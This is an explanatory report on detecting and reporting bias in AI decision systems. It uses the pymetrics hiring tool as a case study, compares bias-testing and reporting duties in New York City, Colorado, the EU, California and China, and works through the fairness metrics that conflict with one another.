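# Detecting and Reporting Bias in AI Systems: Tests, Legal Duties and Evidence

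## What bias in an AI system means and who has to look for it

Employers, banks, hospitals and public authorities use AI systems to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whose loan to approve and which patients need extra care. People call such a system biased when its results are wrong in a consistent direction, most often when they put one group at a disadvantage. The law forbids discrimination based on traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and people who share one of these traits are called a protected group. Several countries require, or have required, the organisations that make or use these systems to test them for bias and report what they find. Researchers, journalists and courts also look for bias independently.

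### One application, from training data to decision

The vendor pymetrics sold employers a screening tool that rates job applicants by how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the vendor's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

An applicant plays 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into two classes. The positive examples are the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job at that employer, and the negative examples are random profiles from the pymetrics database. The classifier then turns each new applicant's results into a score between 0 and 1. The output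 is "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. Employers decide whom to interview, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, far more than anyone will read, so the 41.8% of applications marked "do not recommend" are usually rejected.

Bias can enter at any of these steps. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) described most of them to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

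Bias can enter through the target, the measurable thing a model learns to predict. "A good employee" is not measurable, so someone has to choose a measurable substitute, and each possible choice may favour different groups. The pymetrics model looks for people who play the games the way the chosen employees do, who may or may not be the people who would do the job well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a medical system that used the cost of care to measure medical need. Cost reflected need unequally across groups, and ordinary validation did not reveal the problem because it checks how well a model predicts the target, not whether the target measures the right thing.

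Past decisions can cause the same harm when they serve as labels, the answers attached to the training examples. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will keep rejecting them. If managers have underrated disabled staff, the model cannot detect that the ratings were unfair.

Unrepresentative data can bias a model even when the labels are accurate. If only three of the fifty good employees used to train a hiring model are over 55, and those three came to the job by a different route from the rest, the model will mostly learn the traits of the other forty-seven. Coarse data has a similar effect. Barocas and Selbst give the example of the reputation of an applicant's university, which reveals little about skill and most harms groups whose able members seldom attended famous universities.

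Bias can also come from proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected trait without naming it. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance from home to work was among its best predictors. Because US neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also stand in for race, and Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Deleting the protected trait from the data therefore achieves little because other features still encode it, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) also argues. The pymetrics games contain no names, addresses or schools, but racial gaps still appeared. An employer could also choose a proxy on purpose to hide an intention to discriminate, though Barocas and Selbst thought this much rarer than accidental discrimination by proxy.

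The last source of bias is the way people use the score. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the term deployment bias for cases where people act on a prediction in ways that the system's designers did not model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case in India, where engineers designed fingerprint checks under controlled conditions and the state then used them at ration shops, including on labourers with worn fingerprints. If the operator treats the machine's rejection as final, a labourer whose fingerprint can't be read is refused food. In hiring, the choice of cut-offs also affects how a score is used. Some pymetrics clients saw applicants in three or five tiers instead of two, so the same score could lead to different treatment at different firms.

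### Three meanings of one word

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* treats bias neutrally, as any departure from a standard. The different standards people have in mind explain why they so often misunderstand each other when they talk about bias.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), distinguishes it from random error, which balances out on average. A score that regularly underrates older applicants is biased in this sense, while one that is too high for some and too low for others, with no pattern, is only imprecise. NIST adds that this definition does not cover all the risks, and also sorts bias by origin into systemic, statistical and human.

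Most tests of AI systems look for a difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whatever its cause. The most common measure starts from the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable result. Across all positions, the pymetrics hiring tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But the result depends on whether positions are combined or tested separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data to test.

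Unlawful discrimination is the narrowest sense, and only a legal test can establish it.

A system can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. For example, commuting distance may predict resignations accurately enough that the model makes no systematic error, but using it may still create a gap between racial groups. A gap may be lawful because the job requires the skill that produces it, or it may be noise. Ferrara shows that standard metrics often flag violations in groups too small for the data to support any conclusion. Equal totals do not rule out bias, since a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another until the two cancel out, while individual members of the group are still disadvantaged.

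### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer sets a tool to rank women lower. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule or tool harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Most disputes about AI concern disparate impact because few firms tell their software to discriminate.

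Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment, lays out a disparate-impact case in three steps.

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a gap. If nobody can separate the elements of the decision process for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, which could matter a good deal for a tool assembled from several vendors' parts.
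2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the person complaining can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would serve the purpose with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt.

Barocas and Selbst expected machine learning to fit badly with the middle step, the test of necessity. US courts disagree about how strict this test is, and some accept a significant correlation with job performance, which is the kind of relationship these models are designed to find. A faulty model can be challenged at this step, but one that relies on an accurate proxy, such as commuting distance, may well pass. The outcome then depends largely on whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, which for software may be just another version of the same model.

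Title VII also limits how an employer who finds a gap between groups can correct it. The employer may not adjust test scores by race or sex or use different cut-offs for different groups. The Justice Department has since declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, but the three steps remain in the statute.

European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under Council Directive 2000/43/EC (2000), the European Union's directive on racial equality, indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Whether a less harmful method would have worked is part of the necessity test, not a separate third step. The directive sets no numerical threshold and leaves the use of statistical evidence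 to national rules. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

The pymetrics models had been tested, but gaps still appeared in use. The company said that it worked to remove gaps from each model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers confirmed for seven models that the training procedure included a constraint against adverse impact. A developer can test only on the data it has, and the people who later apply may differ from the people in that data.

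In an invented example, a tool recommends 70% of applicants with experience in the industry and 40% of those without. At launch, half the men and half the women who apply have experience, so the tool recommends 55% of each group and the impact ratio is 1. A year later, layoffs at a rival firm have raised the share of male applicants with experience to 80%, while a recruitment drive among newcomers has lowered the share for women to 30%. The model is unchanged, but it now recommends 64% of men and 49% of women, so the impact ratio has fallen to 0.77.

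Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, list other changes of this kind, such as university recruiting seasons, new skill requirements, vendor updates and changes to an employer's cut-off. They also argue that components that pass tests separately can discriminate together, such as a program that reads CVs, a ranking model from a second vendor and the employer's threshold. Their paper reviews literature and law and does not measure how often any of this happens, but each route is plausible, and a single test before launch would miss all of them.

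The EU's AI Act allows for some of this. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment, and "post-market monitoring" means a provider's review of experience from actual use. The term "substantial modification" covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. Under that wording, a planned update does not count, even if it shifts the results between groups.

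### Who can see what

The AI Act's terms for the two main parties, provider and deployer, are useful outside Europe too. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for private purposes. In the case of the hiring tool, pymetrics is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A firm that builds a tool for its own recruitment is both.

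| Who looks | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design, training data, scores | How each client uses the scores |
| Deployer | Its own applicants, settings and final decisions | The inside of the model, its training data |
| Hired auditor | What the provider and deployer hand over | Proprietary code and data they hold back |
| Regulator | Documents, audit reports, complaints | The running system |
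| Outside researcher | Responses to test applications, or records a firm agrees to share | Whatever the chosen method leaves out |
| Affected person | Their own application and its result | The score, the criteria, other people's results |

Legal responsibility for bias does not necessarily fall on those best able to detect it. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that US employers are legally responsible for discriminatory screening even though they often cannot inspect the model that does it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objected that developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks. The committee also heard that people often do not know AI is affecting them. Someone who does not know that a model rejected them has little reason to complain. The *Joint Statement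 on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued by the US Justice Department and other federal agencies, noted that the inner workings of some systems are unclear even to their developers.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could audit a complete multi-vendor system even if everyone cooperated. That may be too strong. Bommasani and colleagues used the files of one vendor, pymetrics, to find gaps that the vendor's own pooled analysis had not shown, though the files record recommendations and not who got the job. Pymetrics shared the files under a contract that gave it no veto over the research. Researchers without such an agreement can send out fictitious applications, which show how employers respond but not what part an algorithm played, or they can examine a tool on its own, without seeing its results in use.

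Even with access to the scores, no one can test them for bias between groups without knowing which group each person belongs to. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants have no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues left out every position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and they expect their figures to understate the harm.

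## What regulators have required to be tested and reported

The laws on bias testing differ most in where the results go. New York City requires employers to publish them. Colorado passed a law that would have required firms to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered, and the EU's AI Act contains a comparable duty for serious incidents. Other rules require firms to keep their results on file in case an authority asks for them, and China requires providers of generative AI services to submit their tests before opening to the public. Where the results go largely determines who can act on them. Anyone can read published results, including applicants a tool rejected, but results kept on file are of little use to those applicants until an inspector asks for them.

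In 2026, Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education.

### New York City: a yearly audit that employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated employment decision tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) defines these as computer-based tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law covers screening as well as final decisions, so it can apply to a program that only sorts applications into two piles. It does not apply to a program that searches a bank of CVs for people to approach, because those people have not applied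 for a particular job. The law applies only if the job is linked to an office in the city or the employment agency is located there.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. At a minimum, the auditor must calculate selection rates, or scoring rates for tools that give scores, and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit need not cover age or disability. The auditor must be someone who does not work for the employer or the vendor, has no significant financial interest in either, and has not helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

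The employer then posts a summary on the employment section of its website, or links to one. The summary has to give:

- the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool;
- the source of the data, with an explanation;
- the number of people whose category is unknown;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each category.

Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. They must explain that they use such a tool, which qualifications or characteristics it assesses, and how to ask for an accommodation, such as a different form of assessment for a disabled applicant. For job applicants, a general notice on the careers page is enough, though many may never read it.

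The employer or employment agency is responsible for complying with the law. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, and one audit can serve many clients, but the vendor is not liable if nobody audits the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of unaudited use could therefore cost up to $44,000, which is small for a large employer. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced these duties since 5 July 2023, but it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

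Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, though the figure could help someone bring a case under ordinary discrimination laws. Pressure to fix a biased tool therefore has to come from those laws or from public embarrassment.

Auditors must normally use records of the tool in actual use, which can reveal changes after launch that a developer's own tests miss. But an audit may pool records from several employers, even if they hired for different types of jobs. Pooling could hide gaps in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time.

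The auditor may also leave out of the results any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor may not infer an applicant's race or sex from other information, such as a name. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has set no requirements for test data, but the summary must explain where it came from and why the auditor used it.

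### Colorado: a duty to report discrimination, repealed before it began

The Colorado General Assembly's AI Act, *SB24-205* (2024), required the deployer of a high-risk system to tell the attorney general, rather than the public, within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused algorithmic discrimination or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment of the system, tell people when the system made an important decision about them, and publish a statement describing the kinds of high-risk system it used and how it managed the risk of discrimination.

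If firms have to report discrimination only after they discover it, they have a reason not to look for it. The impact assessment partly addressed this problem, because a firm that has to examine its system for discrimination finds it harder to claim that it never noticed any. It is unknown whether the two requirements together would have produced many reports, because no firm ever had to file one.

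The legislature had already moved the start of the Act from February to June 2026 when xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged it in federal court. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 had also singled out the Act as an example of excessive state regulation. Before the legislature acted again, xAI and the Colorado attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April 2026, according to the National Law Review. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

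The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

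The new law applies, for example, when a screening program gives a rental applicant a low score and the landlord refuses them the flat. Before using the program, the landlord must have given clear notice, which can be a prominent public posting. Within 30 days of the refusal, the landlord must describe the decision and the program's part in it in plain language. The applicant can ask for the program's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can have wrong data corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the program's output.

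None of this would show the applicant whether the program rejects one racial group more often than another. The new law does not require anyone to test for bias or report it. *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a summary on Mondaq, lists impact assessments, annual reviews and reports to the attorney general among the requirements that were removed. The law still requires notice, explanation, correction, human review and record-keeping for at least three years.

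Some of the remaining duties could still reveal bias. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and risks, and about updates likely to change its outputs in a way that matters for its use. A developer would probably have to disclose a large gap between groups as a known risk, but only if it had measured the gap. Developers therefore still have an incentive not to test for bias, though a weaker one than before, and the impact assessment is no longer there to offset it.

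The new law also limits firms' ability to pass liability for bias to one another, a practice the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A contract that protects either of them from damages for its own part in the discrimination is void, except in some cases where the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended.

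Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a firm that can correct its violation generally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general may sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many actions the office brought and how many firms failed to correct their violations in time, but this requirement will not produce any figures on bias.

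In May 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's pending challenge could still delay the new law. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims had become moot because the legislature had removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were at the core of the suit.

### The EU: serious incidents reported within days

*Article 73* of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. A serious incident includes a death, serious damage to property, or an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", which include those in discrimination law.

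The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The report is due within 15 days at most, counted from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) learned of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil the evidence before informing the authorities. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the people the system discriminated against.

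Not every biased result has to be reported. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the reportable infringements are those that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". The Act itself does not set that condition. The Commission reasons that the article concerns serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports they have no need to act on. It gives three examples:

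- a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or who live in certain neighbourhoods;
- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

These cases are blatant, but less obvious gaps are harder to judge. The provider has to decide whether such a gap is justified, and the draft guidance sets no size at which a gap becomes reportable. The provider would have to make that legal judgement about its own product within 15 days. A cautious firm might report too much, but a firm worried about lawsuits has good reason to decide that the gap was justified.

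The draft treats causation more broadly. It includes indirect harm, so a provider may still have to report when a person made the final decision. The Commission's example is a recruitment system that discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, after which the employer considers only those who passed. But the draft does not cover harm caused by the deployer's wrong or unexpected use of the system. If an employer's own unusual cut-off created the gap between groups, the provider might not have to report it.

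A shorter deadline of two days applies to a "widespread infringement", which the Act defines by its reach across borders. One form is harm to the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where, for example, the provider is established. A German provider's tool that shut women out of jobs in Spain and Italy seems to fit. The draft defines a collective interest as any interest protected by EU law that a group of people shares. However, its examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is uncertain whether equal treatment in hiring counts.

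A deployer must report an incident itself if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act requires less incident reporting in sectors that already have their own reporting rules. For instance, makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because medical device law already requires them to report injuries. Breaches of fundamental rights, including discrimination, are therefore the only incidents that must be reported under the AI Act in every high-risk sector the article covers.

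On paper, the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. Older guides, including the Commission's announcement of the draft guidance, also give August 2026, but they predate an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates that law to 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general start date in place and that Article 73 has no special date of its own.

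In practice, the incident-reporting duty applies to nobody yet. The Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The Council of the EU explained in a working paper on the proposal that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so other duties in the Act that depend on that label have no practical effect. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reaches the same result in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which says incident reporting will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but Latvijas Banka still describes it as a draft on its page, which was written after the Omnibus.

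### The EU: bias examinations kept on file

Article 10 of the AI Act is the closest the EU comes to a general duty to test for bias. It is meant to prevent the failures that Article 73 deals with after they happen. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. Article 10 emphasizes feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A policing tool can create one if it sends patrols to a district and is then trained on the arrests they make there.

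Article 10 does not prescribe a fairness metric or threshold. It mainly covers data, but bias can also come from other sources, such as the cut-off an employer chooses. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that a deployer's actions can cause bias too, and Article 4a now allows, but does not require, deployers to process sensitive data to look for it. The provider must monitor the system in use under a separate plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

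The results go into the system's technical documentation, which must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider keeps this documentation for the authorities and does not publish it. An equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain documents it needs for its work. Under the Omnibus, it asks the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and can request the documents from the provider or deployer. The equality body keeps any right it has under other laws to approach the firm directly.

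The maximum fine for a provider that does not comply with Article 10 is again €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger.

Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus moved it, along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems, to the same two dates from which incident reporting will apply in practice. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283. Until it is final, each provider has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate examination for bias.

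The postponement also exempts more systems, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, not to individual units, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before December 2027 can keep selling others with an unchanged design. It covers the Act's high-risk duties generally, so it should extend to incident reports as well as to Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged, but systems for private employers and banks have no final date.

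How much this exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each client, and many providers retrain their models regularly. The recital that explains the exemption does not make clear whether retraining on new data changes a system's design. If retraining does not, a hiring tool first sold in 2026 could remain outside the Act's bias rules for as long as employers buy it.

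### California and Colorado insurers: records that may be needed later

California's rules on automated decisions in employment have been in force since 1 October 2025. The state's Civil Rights Council added them to its existing discrimination rules. They do not require bias testing, but when an applicant brings a claim, the court or agency may consider the employer's bias testing or lack of it, including how good and how recent the tests were, what they showed and how the employer responded.

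Employers must also keep the data that goes into and comes out of these systems for four years, so claimants can request it. Failing to test carries no separate fine, but it may weaken an employer's defence in an ordinary discrimination case, where the employer may owe damages. That risk gives employers less reason to avoid testing than they would have if their duties began only when they found bias. But an employer that tests, finds a gap and does nothing has created evidence against itself, and some lawyers may advise against testing for that reason.

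Insurers in Colorado face a firmer duty, which the repeal did not affect. A 2021 statute forbids them to discriminate unfairly through algorithms, predictive models or outside consumer data, which is information beyond the traditional insurance file, such as shopping habits or credit records. The insurance commissioner's rules require insurers to have a governance system for these tools and to document their tests for unfair discrimination, including the method, the results and the steps they took in response. Insurers send the state's Division of Insurance regular compliance reports and keep the underlying documents for inspection. The rules began with life insurers in 2023 and now also cover car and health insurers.

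In September 2023 the Division also published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for racial bias. To make up for missing data on race, insurers would have estimated each applicant's race from name and address, then checked whether approval rates differed between groups by five percentage points or more. New York City, by contrast, forbids its auditors to fill in missing data this way.

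Senate Bill 26-189 treats insurers covered by the 2021 statute as complying with the bill's requirements in their insurance business, but not in their hiring. From January 2027, a Colorado insurer will therefore have to test its pricing model for unfair discrimination, while the new AI law will not require Colorado landlords or banks to do such testing.

### China: tests before a service opens

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which in practice they do before launch. Providers must also prevent discrimination when they choose training data, design algorithms and run the service.

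TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since taken over its role. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, nine of which concern discriminatory content: one each for ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health, and one for other kinds of discrimination. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each discrimination risk. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate check makes sure the model does not pass simply by refusing harmless questions.

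These tests find offensive or prejudiced content. A chatbot could pass all of them and still rate CVs with women's names lower, because the question bank does not compare how the model treats two groups of people. The pass rate also covers all 31 risks together, so a good overall figure is weak evidence about discrimination. The list also includes political content that the state forbids, which concerns the regulator at least as much as discrimination does. A provider that breaks the measures faces penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws, or a warning, an order to correct the fault or a suspension of the service.

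### Which duties are in force in December 2026

| Regime | What the firm must do | Where the result goes | Deadline | Main penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer obtains an independent bias audit | Public website | Before use, then every year | Up to $1,500 per violation | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | Deployer reports discrimination it discovers | Attorney general | 90 days from discovery | State consumer-protection penalties | No, repealed in May 2026 |
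| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Deployer explains adverse decisions; no bias test | Person affected | 30 days from decision | Up to $20,000 per violation | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | Market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | €15 million or 3% of turnover | On paper only; binds from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products |
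| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Provider examines data for bias | Provider's file, for authorities | Before sale | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, starts on the same two dates |
| California employment rules | Employer keeps records; testing is voluntary | Employer's file | Records kept four years | Damages in a discrimination case | Yes |
| Colorado insurance rules | Insurer tests and documents the results | Insurer's file, with reports to the regulator | Regular reports | Penalties under insurance law | Yes |
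| China, generative AI measures | Provider tests content, including for discrimination | Internet regulator | Before launch | Correction order or suspension | Yes |

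## Fairness metrics and the proofs that they conflict

Outside New York City, most of the laws described above let a firm choose its own fairness metric, a formula that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. The choice matters because a tool can pass one metric and fail another. Researchers have proved that in most realistic cases no tool can pass all the common metrics.

### One hiring tool, seven metrics

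In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, Napolitano (2026) imagines an employer with 100 applicants from each of two groups. Fifty applicants in group A are qualified, and 20 in group B are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The employer's screening tool recommends 50 people from group A, 40 of them qualified, and 20 from group B, 16 of them qualified.

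In the formulas, Y = 1 means an applicant is qualified and R = 1 means the tool recommends them. The vertical bar means "among", so P(R = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the tool recommends.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(R = 1 | A) = P(R = 1 | B)

The tool fails, because it recommends 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

The impact ratio compares the same rates by division:

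P(R = 1 | B) ÷ P(R = 1 | A) = 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40

The tool's ratio is therefore far below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on hiring tests. As Sharma and Molamohammadi describe the guidelines, an employer whose ratio fell below that threshold had to justify the procedure.

A ratio of selection rates can exaggerate a gap or hide one. If an employer picks 5% of one group and 3.9% of another, the ratio is 0.78, and the employer fails a 0.80 threshold over a difference of about one percentage point. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 72% of another, the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the lender passes, although it rejects the second group almost three times as often as the first.

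Equal opportunity compares only the people who are qualified:

P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(R = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed this metric for cases where people clearly want one outcome, such as getting a loan. The tool passes because it finds 80% of the qualified people in each group (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people it misses, which is 20% in both groups.

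Equalised odds, from the same paper, adds a second condition for the people who are not qualified:

P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(R = 1 | Y = 0, B)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the tool recommends. It is 20% in group A (10 out of 50) and 5% in group B (4 out of 80), so the tool fails a test that requires equal FPRs. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, and unqualified people in group A get that benefit four times as often as those in group B.

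Predictive parity looks at the same counts from the employer's side and requires a recommendation to be equally reliable for both groups:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, B)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people the tool selects who are qualified. It is 80% in both groups, so the tool satisfies predictive parity. But predictive parity does not cover the people the tool rejects. Among them, 20% of group A are qualified, compared with only 5% of group B.

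Calibration applies to tools that give scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as the same chance of the outcome at every score S, whatever the group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B)

A stricter version also requires the score to equal that chance, so that in each group, 60% of the people who score 0.6 are qualified.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people get similar chances:

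D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two applicants are for the purposes of the job, from 0 to 1. M(x) stands for applicant x's chances of each outcome, and D is the gap between the two applicants' chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 90% chance of a recommendation, the other must have at least an 80% chance. A fixed cut-off breaks this rule because nearly identical applicants just above and below it get opposite results. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow some randomness in the decisions.

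The worked example contains too little information to test individual fairness, which requires someone to define the distance d first. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) defines one for job applicants based partly on the difference in their job experience. But if discrimination kept group B out of the trade for years, that distance would treat the resulting lack of experience as a legitimate difference. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to challenge, and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

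### Even a perfect tool fails demographic parity

A tool that made no mistakes would recommend the 50 qualified people in group A and the 20 in group B. Its impact ratio would still be 0.40.

Suppose the employer keeps the total at 70 but requires 35 recommendations from each group. Even a tool that correctly identifies every qualified person must now leave out 15 qualified people in group A. It must also recommend 15 unqualified people in group B, because that group has only 20 qualified members. Passing the four-fifths rule requires slightly fewer mistakes. The tool could recommend 38 people from group A and 32 from group B, leaving out 12 qualified people and recommending 12 unqualified ones.

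| | Original tool | Perfect tool | Best possible tool, 35 from each group | Original tool plus 12 unqualified people from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended (A, B) | 50, 20 | 50, 20 | 35, 35 | 50, 32 |
| Impact ratio | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Qualified people found (A, B) | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% | 70%, 100% | 80%, 80% |
| False positive rate (A, B) | 20%, 5% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 19% | 20%, 20% |
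| Recommendations that are right (A, B) | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 57% | 80%, 50% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 28 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

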